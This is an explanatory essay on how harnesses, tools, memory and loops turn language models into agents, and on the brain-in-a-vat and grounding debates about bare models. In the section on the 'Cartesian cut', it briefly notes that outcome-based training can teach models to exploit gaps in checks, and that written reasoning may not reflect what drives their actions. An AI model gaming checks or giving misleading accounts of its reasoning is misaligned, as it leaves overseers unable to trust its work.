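# How harnesses, tools, memory and embodiment shape what AI agents can do, and the brain-in-a-vat analogy

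## What surrounds a language model when it works as an agent?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns text. It can write a command to delete a file, but it can't run the command. An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that can run its commands. The software gives the model a task, runs the commands the model writes, and sends back the results, repeating the last two steps until the work ends. Programmers call this software a harness, or sometimes a scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming.

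In their survey of such systems, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) represent an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness. They ask whether the model, the harness or the fit between them limits performance. The answer affects whether a company waits for the next model or rewrites its harness software.

### One call to a model

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains what happens in a single call to a language model. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model generates more tokens one at a time, and software converts those back into text. Every model has a context window, which limits the total number of tokens in the prompt and reply of a single call.

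A language model retains nothing between calls. *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a programming tutorial from Educated Guesswork, demonstrates this by connecting a small open model, mistral-small, to a text box. The user types "My shirt is blue" and then asks what colour the shirt is. The model replies that it cannot see what the user is wearing, because the question reached it as a new prompt without the earlier message. A few lines of code fix this by keeping a list of everything both sides have written and sending the whole list each time. The same model, unchanged, then answers correctly.

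An ordinary chat product is therefore already a thin harness. It stores the conversation, labels who wrote what, and resends all of it with every message. A bare model, strictly speaking, gets one prompt and returns one reply, with no tools, stored memory or loop. Even that single request usually passes through some wrapping. The tutorial shows the raw text that reaches each model. Mistral-small got a paragraph of standing instructions before the sentence about the shirt, while Google's Gemma got the sentence with a few markers around it. With Codex, Bolin notes, OpenAI's server fixes the order of the prompt's opening items and controls the system message. So the border between model and harness is a little blurry, though clear enough for most purposes.

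### The parts of a harness

Guo and colleagues divide a harness into six components: an observation interface, a context manager, a control loop, an action interface, a store for state and files, and a layer for checks and permissions. The parts are easier to follow in roughly the order a programmer would add them.

The system prompt is standing text that the harness puts before the task to describe the agent's work and the rules it should follow. Codex adds a message about file permissions, network access and when to ask the user for approval. It adds another that gives the current folder and the type of command shell, which the model would not otherwise know. The harness sends all of this with every call, so a long system prompt adds to the cost of each one.

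Tool descriptions come next. A tool is a function that the harness can run, and its description is a short structured entry with a name, a sentence on what the tool does, and the parameters it takes. Codex's main tool, "shell", requires a command and optionally takes a working folder and a time limit in milliseconds. A harness can also collect tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common format that servers use to list the tools they offer. The model gets all its tools in one list, wherever they come from.

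To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and fills in its parameters. Nothing happens until a parser in the harness picks this text out of the reply, finds the matching function and runs it. Guo and colleagues stress that a proposed action is not an executed one, and that a harness may reject or repair the proposal. The tutorial gives the model a tool that reads the temperature of a named room, then requests the temperature without naming a room. On some runs the model fills in "living room", and on others it generates a question about which room to check. The tool has no thermometer behind it and always returns 25, so the model, which has no other source for the temperature, reports 25°C.

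The harness then appends the result to the context, and the wording of that result can matter. The same author added a tool that turns on the heating. When the tool returned an empty string, the model switched the heating on and then told the user it had no access to any devices. The author worked around this by making the tool return a sentence confirming that the heat was on. The author tested only one small model over a handful of runs, and expects a stronger model to do better. For very long results, such as a 2,000-line log, *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes harnesses that keep the beginning and end and save the full text to a file, which the agent can read if needed.

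Within a task, an agent's memory is its context. When the context nears the context window's limit, the harness can drop the oldest part (truncation) or replace the history with a summary (compaction). Codex compacts automatically once the history passes a set length. Between tasks, the agent keeps only what is saved on disk. Osmani describes instruction files, with names like AGENTS.md, that the agent can edit and the harness loads at the start of every session, so a note written on Monday is in the prompt on Tuesday.

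Commands can hang and network requests can fail, so a harness also needs a time limit for each command, a rule for retrying, and a limit on the whole run. Normally the model's own output ends the run. Codex, for example, stops when the model returns a message with no tool call. Otherwise the run ends when it reaches the overall limit, which can determine the score. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran coding agents on a private set of tasks and found that in 22 of the 81 runs that timed out, the agent had already produced a correct patch. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three open-source harnesses, each with the same two models, and found that each harness had its own typical way of failing, regardless of the model. OpenHands-SDK tended to fail at checking its work or to run out of turns, while OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out.

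### The tool loop

Put together, the parts make a short program:

```
context = system_prompt + tool_descriptions + memory_files + task
steps = 0

while steps < MAX_STEPS and time remains:
    if context is close to the window's limit:
        context = compact(context)

    reply = model(context)              # the model's turn
    context = context + reply

    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply                    # normal ending

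    call = parse(reply)
    if call is malformed or forbidden:
        result = error message
    else:
        result = run(call, TIMEOUT)     # something happens in the world

    context = context + result
    steps = steps + 1

return "stopped at the limit"           # the harness ends the run
```

The tutorial's complete agent has fewer than 350 lines of code. Real products add a great deal, mostly error handling and more tools.

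The table illustrates the loop with an invented example of how an agent might fix a real bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django once accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break. It checked names against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, and in Python `$` matches at the end of a text but also just before a final line break. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, in two places in one file. Both the bug and the fix appear in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

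| Call | New text in the prompt | The model's reply | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt, tool descriptions, current folder, and the task: usernames may end in a line break, and should not | Shell call: `grep -rn "UsernameValidator" django/contrib/auth` | Runs the search and appends the matching lines |
| 2 | The matching lines, among them two class definitions in `validators.py` | Shell call: `cat django/contrib/auth/validators.py` | Runs it and appends the text of the file |
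| 3 | The file, with `^[\w.@+-]+$` in both classes | Shell call that swaps `$` for `\Z` on both lines | Checks that the agent may write to this folder, runs the command, which prints nothing, and appends "exit code 0" |
| 4 | "exit code 0" | Shell call: `python tests/runtests.py auth_tests.test_validators` | Starts a clock, runs the tests, appends the end of their output |
| 5 | A report that the tests passed | A sentence stating that both validators now refuse a final line break | Finds no tool call, shows the sentence to the user and stops |

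The second column lists only what is new at each call, but the model also receives everything from the earlier rows. The fifth prompt therefore holds the task, four tool calls and four results. The model has no memory of its earlier searches apart from this record in the prompt.

The model decided where to look, what was wrong, what to change, whether to run tests and when to declare the job finished. The harness determined what information the model started with, whether it could write to the file, how long the tests could run and how much of their output came back. The harness also accepted the model's decision to stop, which a stricter one might not have done. Neither the model nor the harness tried a username with a line break in it, and Django's existing tests didn't cover that case, so they would have passed before the edit as well. A harness that required a test that fails on the old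 code and passes on the new would have sent the model back for a sixth call. If the model had started Django's entire test suite at call 4, the tests might have run out of time, and the model would then have had to work from a timeout message in the fifth prompt.

Rogge (2026), in *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, puts current benchmark tasks at tens or hundreds of tool calls, far more than five. If each step adds *m* tokens and the harness resends the history with every call, it sends about *mn*²/2 tokens of history over *n* calls. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens at each of 100 steps ends with a history of 100,000 tokens, but the harness has sent about five million in total. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth and explains that Codex begins each new prompt with an exact copy of the previous one, so the server can reuse the computation it has already done for that part. Changing the list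 of tools partway through a run breaks the match and loses the saving.

### Where the loop came from

The pattern dates from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which combined two lines of work that had stayed mostly apart. Some researchers had language models reason step by step in text without access to outside information, while others had them issue actions with little reasoning in between. ReAct (for "reasoning" and "acting") alternates the two. At step *t*, the agent chooses its next action based on its context, *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ), which contains all observations and actions so far. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of all language. An action from *L*, called a "thought", changes nothing outside the agent and brings back no observation, but it is added to the context and so affects later actions.

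For question answering, ReAct gave a frozen model, Google's PaLM-540B, a few worked examples and three actions: search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on the page, and finish with an answer. The "finish" action is the stopping rule. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 56.3% for reasoning alone and 58.9% for acting alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, it scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning alone. The model sometimes got stuck repeating its previous thought and action. A step limit can end such a loop, but it doesn't fix the underlying problem.

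Critics later disputed why the method worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traces the gains in sequential tasks, such as a text-based household game, to worked examples that closely resembled the test problems, and finds no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions. This is a serious objection to the ReAct paper's explanation, but less so to the loop itself, which has stayed in use longer than the prompts it was introduced with. Osmani calls the main agent loop of 2026 a ReAct loop, and *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes the reference agent of Terminal-Bench, a leading benchmark, as a ReAct-style loop that sends keystrokes to a terminal.

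### "Scaffold" and "harness"

The term "scaffold" compares the model to a building with structures around it. AISafety.info says the term's origin is unclear and cites *PromptChainer*, a paper on chaining prompts, as an early case. "Harness" has a longer history, which *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces from the tack that connects and controls a horse to the software test harness, which runs code under controlled conditions, and then to the evaluation harness, which runs a model through a benchmark. The evaluation sense is still in use, so a benchmark run can involve two harnesses, one for working on the task and one for grading the outcome.

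The newer sense spread quickly. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) cites OpenAI's engineering posts on Codex as an example. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, the phrase "harness engineering" came into use in February 2026, first in a passing mention by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto and then in a longer discussion by Viv Trivedy of LangChain, which makes agent software. Osmani credits Trivedy with coining it.

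Some writers distinguish between "scaffold" and "harness". In Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, the scaffold is the system prompt, tool descriptions and output format, and the harness is the loop that calls the model and determines when to stop. But *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a running harness keeps rebuilding and extending the scaffold, so the two do not stay separate. Using both words for the whole layer around the model is simpler and loses little.

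### Two benchmarks and how to read their scores

Much of the evidence on harnesses comes from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent tries to fix 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent gets the original bug report, and tests it never sees check its work. Some of those tests fail until the agent fixes the bug, and others check that the fix has broken nothing else. In Terminal-Bench, an agent tries to complete whole jobs at a command line, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having a written instruction, a sealed software environment, tests that check the outcome, and a sample solution.

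Both benchmarks need careful interpretation. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its engineers had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found material faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. They also found that some of the answers had been in leading models' training data. The Django fix in the table above is the answer to one of the problems, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce it from little more than the problem's identifier. A model that can reproduce an answer this way depends less on a good harness, so the scores may hide differences between harnesses. Terminal-Bench keeps changing, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks, while version 4.0, from August 2026, has 66 by the count in Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. The Terminal-Bench maintainers also gave every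 task in version 4.0 a time limit of eight hours so that leading models would rarely reach it.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves in one attempt, often averaged over several runs. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in *k* attempts. The two scores can differ widely. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task has a pass@1 of 60%, but it will solve about 99% of tasks (1 − 0.4⁵) at least once in five attempts. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never the others scores 60% on both measures.

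Differences between scores are measured in percentage points, by subtracting one score from the other. In *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026), a test of everyday computer tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%, a gap of 1.1 percentage points. A rise from 10% to 20% is a gain of 10 percentage points and also a doubling, so a harness that "doubles performance" may have added few percentage points or many, depending on the model's starting score.

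## What does it mean to compare a bare model to a brain in a vat?

In the philosophical thought experiment of the brain in a vat, a brain floats in a tank of nutrients, and a computer wired to its nerves gives it all the experiences of an ordinary life. Several writers have compared language models to such a brain, though they don't all mean the same thing. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, calls the original ChatGPT a brain in a vat because it had no tools and no search, and describes the harness as its body. Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *Brain in a Vat*, raise the more basic objection that a language model's words have no connection to the things they name. A harness gives the model tools, but it is harder to tell whether it also connects the model's words to things. That depends on what the original thought experiment showed.

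### Putnam's argument

In Hilary Putnam's version, from the first chapter of his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, all thinking creatures are brains in a vat and always have been. A computer responds to what they try to do, so a brain that tries to raise its hand sees and feels a hand go up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* notes that no evil scientist put the brains there. This rules out an indirect link between the brains and trees through a scientist who had seen trees.

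Putnam held that such a brain could not think about trees, because he held that a word or an image represents a thing only if it has the right causal connection to that thing. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a Martian who has never been near a tree but sees a blob of paint that happens to look like one. The Martian's mental image may match a human's image of a tree exactly, but it doesn't represent a tree, because trees had no part in producing it. Similarly, a vatted brain's word "tree" connects at most to whatever in the computer produces its tree experiences, and the same is true of its words "brain" and "vat".

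Putnam used this causal view of reference to argue against scepticism. Suppose a brain in a vat thinks "I am a brain in a vat". In its language, "vat" refers to the vats of its simulated world, where it has a body, so the sentence is false. The sentence is also false for a person with a real body. The thought is therefore false whoever has it, and anyone can know that it is false. A common reply is that if meaning depends on causes we can't inspect, we don't know what our own words mean either. *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* (Ludwig, 1992) describes and rejects this reply. Putnam's argument doesn't apply to a brain that surgeons removed from its body last night, because it learned the word "tree" among real trees and its word still refers to them.

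Putnam's premise matters more for language models than his conclusion about scepticism. If he was right, a speaker can use "tree" fluently and still not be talking about trees.

### Meaning, intelligence and use

Writers use the brain-in-a-vat image to support three separate claims about bare models. The meaning claim is that a model's words have no meaning because the model has never had contact with the things they name. The intelligence claim is that nothing can be generally intelligent without a body. The use claim is only that a bare model can't look things up, remember things or act.

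Whether a model's words have meaning is a separate question from whether it can act. Even if every word a bare model produces refers to the world exactly as a person's words do, the model still can't open the Django file in the earlier example. If its words had no meaning, a harness could still run the command it writes and fix the bug. The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* conflates the two questions when it introduces an experiment by the company Altera, which put 1,000 agents built on ChatGPT into the video game Minecraft. According to the article, language models don't know what their words mean and don't do anything, and connecting them to the game solves both problems, because two agents that trade a pickaxe now both know what "pickaxe" refers to. The game certainly gave the models something to do. But the claim that it gave their words a meaning they lacked before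 is philosophical, and videos of the agents can't establish it.

### Do a bare model's words refer to anything?

The worry about meaning is older than language models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes its classic forms. In John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions fluently by following rules, without understanding any of the answers. Stevan Harnad (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more Chinese. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol to something outside the symbol system, such as sight or touch. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that in training, a model learns patterns in how people describe the world but is never exposed to the patterns in the world that those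 descriptions are about.

Ma and colleagues gave one session of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, the remark "It is hot today" and let it chat with a second session. After a few exchanges about sunscreen and ice cream, the two sessions did little but thank each other. Ma and colleagues take this as an example of Harnad's dictionary, in which symbols lead only to other symbols. The evidence is thin. OpenAI had trained both programs to be polite, neither had a task, and people who can see also get stuck in polite exchanges. Ma and colleagues report only one conversation, and they ran no comparison with a model that had any sensory contact with the world.

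The strongest reply uses Putnam's own theory. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) contrasts ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with a student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. Luke has never met Peano, and the one thing he believes about him is wrong. His word still refers to Peano because he got the name from a sentence in an article, and its use there traces back to Peano through a long chain of speakers. In a similar example from Putnam, a person who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech.

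A language model's training text has the same kind of history. People who had seen trees wrote about them, and the model learned "tree" from what they wrote. Putnam designed his scenario so that the vatted brains have no such history, and his argument depends on that. Ma and colleagues borrow his image, but the model they apply it to does have this history.

For Mandelkern and Linzen, whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants don't. They leave that question open. They also discuss only whether the words refer, which requires less than the model itself meaning something by them.

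Putnam would probably have resisted this use of his theory. In the same chapter he considers a machine that converses well about apples but has no sense organs. He grants that its programmers link it causally to apples, but finds the link too weak, because the machine would go on talking in the same way if all the apples in the world vanished. But a person who has only read about apples would also do so until they heard the news, and "Napoleon" still refers to a man who has been dead for two centuries. If Putnam's test is right, though, a harness can affect whether a model's words refer to things. A bare model's weights stay fixed after training, so it could learn that the apples were gone only from its prompt, while a model with a search tool could find out by searching. Whether the words of language models mean anything is still disputed. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*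 (2025) denies it in its title, and *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the field deeply divided.

### Thinking without senses

In March 2023 the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a debate on whether language models need sensory grounding to think and understand. Yann LeCun, Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning argued that they do, while David Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan argued that they don't. Chalmers (2024) gives his full argument in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*

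Chalmers begins with a case more extreme than any language model, a "pure thinker" that has never had senses or even mental images. It might start by judging that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, which he takes as a reason to think it possible unless something rules it out. He then considers theories that might rule it out. Each has a weak form, on which some thoughts depend on the senses, the body or the environment, and a strong form, on which all thoughts do. The weak forms are plausible, but only the strong forms would exclude a pure thinker, and he finds little support for them, least of all for thoughts about numbers.

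A pure thinker could think about itself, causes, and hypotheses about the structure of the outside world, but it could not fully grasp "red" or "loud", or perhaps "walking". It also could not see an object and think "that one". If it could also send and receive text, much of this would change. It could come to think about Barack Obama by reading sentences about him, because the name in those sentences traces back through other people to Obama himself. It still could not fully grasp "red", though it could use the word well in conversation, as a colour scientist who had never seen colours could.

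Chalmers concludes only that a lack of senses doesn't show that language models can't think. His argument rests on what is conceivable, which is weak evidence about what anyone can build, and he concedes that a human born with no senses would very likely never learn to think. He does cite some evidence from real models. Pavlick and others found that models trained only on text about colours or directions develop an internal layout of them very close to the one in models that also process images. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 with and without vision on the same exams. In the results that Ma and colleagues reproduce, both versions scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam. With vision, GPT-4 scored 163 rather than 161 on the law school admission test, and 36 rather than 38 on a chemistry olympiad paper. Since most of these questions can be answered without seeing anything, the results mainly show that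 vision adds little to tasks people have already put into words.

### Does general intelligence need a body?

Ma and colleagues define a generally intelligent agent as one that can perform unlimited tasks, generate new tasks for itself, act on a system of values, and rely on a model of the world that reflects reality. They argue that language models lack the unity of knowing and acting, an idea they take from the philosopher Wang Yangming. In their view, people learn by trying things and failing, and a model that only compresses the records of other people's attempts won't know what to do in a new situation. As evidence, they cite exams on which GPT-4 did well where memorising helps and badly where reasoning does. For example, it scored 23% on mathematics questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Later models became far better at mathematics without getting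 bodies, so these scores no longer support the claim.

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue more directly for a body. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a machine that equals people across a broad range of tasks.) Their first main argument is that a sentence is someone's interpretation of a scene and leaves most of it out. Whether you can eat this banana depends on whose it is, whether it is wax, and whether the meal has started. Even the fact that yellow bananas are safe is known only because somebody has eaten them. Their second is that there is no agreed test for AGI, so people will have to judge whether a machine has reached it, and most researchers would not accept that one had until a robot had coped with ordinary life for a long time. They may well be right about the researchers, but this argument is about what would persuade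 people, and a system could have an ability for years before it persuaded anyone.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept half of this. They collect five published definitions of intelligence and draw out four properties that together satisfy all of them:

- Motivation needs grounding, because a system that only predicts symbols has no reason to rank one state above another.
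- Prediction does not need it. Language models predict text very well from its statistics alone.
- An understanding of causes needs interaction, since an agent has to act and see what changes.
- Learning from experience needs feedback from outside to mark some results as better than others.

They argue that none of the four requires a body. Programs have learned chess and Go by trial and error in virtual environments. As an example of what intelligence without a body could look like, they describe a language model that browses the web, keeps its memory in files, writes its own tools, and tries to earn a set sum of money by a deadline. A human helps it pass identity checks but contributes no ideas.

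The conclusion depends on which abilities the definition of intelligence includes. Adding an intuitive grasp of physical objects changes the answer, and Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could lead to different conclusions. They also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, and that a body may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition. Their disagreement with Tan and Jaiswal is partly about the meaning of "embodiment". Tan and Jaiswal count a virtual environment as embodiment, while Ma and Narayanan reserve the word for physical presence, so an agent moving around a simulated house would be embodied only by Tan and Jaiswal's definition.

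Ma and Narayanan's web agent is a model in a harness, with files, tools and a loop. If they are right, a bare model falls short of intelligence mainly because it can't act and see the result, and ordinary software can supply that ability.

### What a working vat would need

The thought experiment assumes that a brain could function without its body. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) tried to specify the equipment this would require. The brain needs fluid to float in and a blood supply that carries oxygen and glucose. Blood flow has to rise in each small region as the neurons there become active, and only the brain's activity determines where and when. So the support system must respond to the brain from moment to moment, and the brain must in turn regulate the support system.

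Producing the false experiences is harder still. A device on the optic nerve would have to stimulate every fibre in step with the brain's own attempts to move its eyes. No computer could calculate all of this in time, or store every scene in advance, because the number of possible movement sequences grows too fast. The best solution, and probably the only one, is to give the brain real sensors and limbs that it controls. The vat would then sustain itself, sense and move, which would make it an unusual kind of body.

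Thompson and Cosmelli were writing about consciousness and said nothing about language or the ability to do tasks, but some of their reasoning also applies to AI agents. The input a brain needs depends on what it has just done, so a fixed recording won't work. Likewise, a coding agent can't work from test results recorded before it edited the file.

Thompson and Cosmelli's main point does not apply to language models. They borrow from the philosopher Susan Hurley the condition that such a thought experiment works only if one can unplug the brain from one set of surroundings and plug it into another, and they argue that a living brain fails it. A language model easily meets this condition because its weights are a file that needs no blood supply and can sit on a disk for a year unharmed. Golev made this kind of switch when he ran the same two models in three different harnesses.

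### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) also compares models with brains, but it focuses on control rather than meaning or consciousness. It examines which part of a system chooses actions, checks their results and corrects course.

Control evolved before prediction. The bacterium *E. coli* has no neurons, yet it senses chemicals and steers towards higher concentrations of useful ones. Nervous systems added layers to this loop of sensing and acting. In animals, circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem maintain posture and breathing, others select among competing actions, and the cortex predicts what each action would lead to. The newer layers adjust the older ones and seldom replace them. Prediction evolved because it improved control. Each layer keeps its own internal state while constantly exchanging signals with the others.

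Engineers build agents in the opposite order. They first train a model to predict text, then surround it with a harness, software that turns some of the model's output into actions. The paper calls the boundary between model and harness the Cartesian cut, after Descartes' division of mind from body, but uses the term only to describe a software design, not to make a claim about minds. The harness usually controls permissions, time limits, retries, stopping rules and the format of memory, and the model can take these into account only if the harness writes them into the prompt. Everything passes between the two through a narrow channel of text, including information that a brain never has to put into words, such as how confident it is or how far a movement missed.

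The design has advantages. Human text records many solutions that people found, and mistakes they corrected, by acting in the world, so a model trained on it starts with a lot of know-how that it would otherwise have to discover by trial and error. The model can write a calculation as code and have a program do the arithmetic correctly. Because each action is a piece of text, developers can log it, block it or run it in a sealed environment.

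The paper also expects particular weaknesses:

- Small changes to the prompt format or to a tool's description can change results, even when the task stays the same. A model may therefore look weaker than it is, and a minor repair to the harness can release a large and unforeseen gain.
- A model's written reasoning passes through the same channel as its actions and looks like an explanation of them, but it may not reflect the computation that produced them.
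- A model trained on records of other people's actions may judge poorly what will work with these particular tools, and its errors build up. McAteer gives the arithmetic: an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). This assumes that it never notices and repairs a mistake, which good agents often do.

*The Cartesian Cut* reports no new experiments, so these are predictions, which it supports with earlier work. It sorts agent designs into three pathways by where control is located.

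A model used as a bounded service plans, forecasts or checks, and a human decides whether to act. The paper's examples include Scientist AI, a proposal from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains the world and states its uncertainty without pursuing goals in it. The danger shifts to how people use the advice. They can come to follow it without checking it, and badly calibrated advice can do harm on a large scale.

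Cartesian agents, which include most current products, divide control between the model and the harness. They have the advantages and weaknesses above.

Integrated agents learn control from the results of their own actions. The game-playing programs MuZero and Dreamer work this way, as do robot models that turn images and instructions directly into movement. Such systems should handle disturbances better and depend less on the details of a harness. But they need large amounts of interaction data, which is expensive to collect, and they give outsiders fewer places to inspect or block a decision.

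Current agents are moving towards integration. Developers now train models on long sequences of tool calls and reward the outcome, so a model can learn when to stop or how to recover from an error without a rule in the harness. McAteer describes the same trend from an engineer's perspective. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several context windows through compaction, and Anthropic recently deleted 80% of Claude Code's system prompt. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that rewarding outcomes also teaches models to exploit gaps in the checks. This training may also make a model harder to separate from the harness it trained in, if the model comes to depend on that harness.

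### Where the comparison breaks down

Putnam's brain and a bare model differ in almost every respect that matters to the three claims.

| | Brain in Putnam's vat | Bare model | Model in a harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Rich, continuous and false | One prompt, often true | A prompt, then the results of tool calls |
| Does the input respond to its actions? | Yes, constantly | No, the call ends with the reply | Yes, after each tool call |
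| Link between its words and real trees | None | Through the people who wrote its training text | The same, plus whatever its tools bring back |
| Memory of earlier events | Yes | Only what the prompt contains | Whatever the harness stores |
| Effect on the real world | None | Only through a person or program that uses the reply | Through its tools as well |

The bare model is better off than the brain on the meaning claim, because people in contact with the world wrote the text it learned from. It is much worse off on interaction. A brain in a vat could learn to juggle, since the computer would show it each dropped ball. It could also run experiments, remember them and change its mind, though all its discoveries would be about a simulated world. Among AI systems, agents in simulated environments, such as Altera's agents in Minecraft, are most like Putnam's brain. A bare model is closer to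 Chalmers' thinker that has only text, but is further limited because it gets one message and keeps no memory of it.

A model in ordinary use also differs from a brain in a vat because it isn't sealed off from the world. A person who asks a chatbot about a broken program can paste in the error message, run the command it suggests, and paste back the result. That person is slowly doing the harness's job by hand, and the model gets true information about a real computer, though a strictly bare model would never receive the pasted result. The model's replies also reach the world through people, which is why *The Cartesian Cut* counts persuasion and bad advice among the risks of systems that can't act for themselves. The use claim is therefore a matter of degree, and experiments are needed to find out how much a bare model can do.

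## How much use is a model without tools, memory or a loop?

Some writers on agents think a model is hardly any use on its own. *Agent harness*, an introduction for programmers, describes a bare model as a text completion machine without hands, eyes or memory, and concludes that this isn't enough for anyone who wants to achieve something useful. McAteer points to the original ChatGPT of November 2022, his example of a brain in a vat, which had only its training data and the user's prompt to work from. It also didn't write out long reasoning before answering, as newer models do. Rift Dispatch's *Most of the agent is the harness*, a newsletter article, credits the gains in its examples to memory, tools and scheduling, and points out that none of these are in a model's weights.

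Together, these views imply that a bare model is of little use and that most of the improvement since 2022 came from the software around it. McAteer only partly agrees. He thinks that agents became noticeably better at the end of 2025 because models and harnesses had improved together, and that a loop amplifies a model's existing ability without adding any. In spring 2023, programs such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI ran the models of the day in a loop and asked them to act as autonomous employees. The models made too many mistakes at each step, and the loop compounded them. The first version of Devin, a programming agent, later succeeded on only about 15% of tasks in a test by the research group Answer.AI.

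A model without tools, memory or a loop lacks four abilities, but that makes it useless only if most useful work requires at least one of them. It can't look anything up, so Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026 with a knowledge cutoff in June, has no information about that August on its own. It can't check its work by running it, so it may reread a program carefully and still miss that the program crashes. It keeps nothing from one call to the next, and it can't change anything outside its reply.

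### Which tasks need a harness?

A bare model by definition can't do jobs that require changing or remembering something, such as editing a repository, booking a train or running a month-long project.

Other jobs depend on information that an agent can get only by acting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes ProgramBench, a test in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write source code that behaves the same way. The agent has no internet access or decompiling tools, so it learns the details by running the program and watching the output. In a small open-source harness, Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests. The system card also covers FrontierSWE v2, whose tasks include porting a physics program from Fortran to Rust. The strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on each task.

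A bare model can try to answer factual questions, do long calculations and read fine detail in an image, but it should do better with a harness that lets it look up facts, run the calculations as code and enlarge parts of the image.

A harness adds less to explaining, translating, drafting and many mathematical proofs, because the material is already in the prompt or the model's weights and the output is text. This argument rests on the nature of the tasks, and it could be wrong in particular cases. For example, a translator sometimes needs to look up a term, and a proof may depend on a recent result.

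### Scores with and without tools

AI labs sometimes test the same model twice, once with tools and once without. Most of the scores below come from Anthropic. The DeepSeek scores come from DeepSeek's own description of its model, as listed in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a collection of published results. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.

| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in percentage points |
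|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
| ArXivMath | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 91.3% | 93.9% | 2.6 |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 43.6 |
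| Chartography | Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | 47.6 |
| Chartography | Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 53.4 |

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, and most of the questions are hard even for specialists. When Anthropic tested its models without tools, they could reason at length before answering but had only the question and what they had learned in training. With tools, they could also search the web, open pages and run code. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the records for answers that came from such sources, which counted as wrong.

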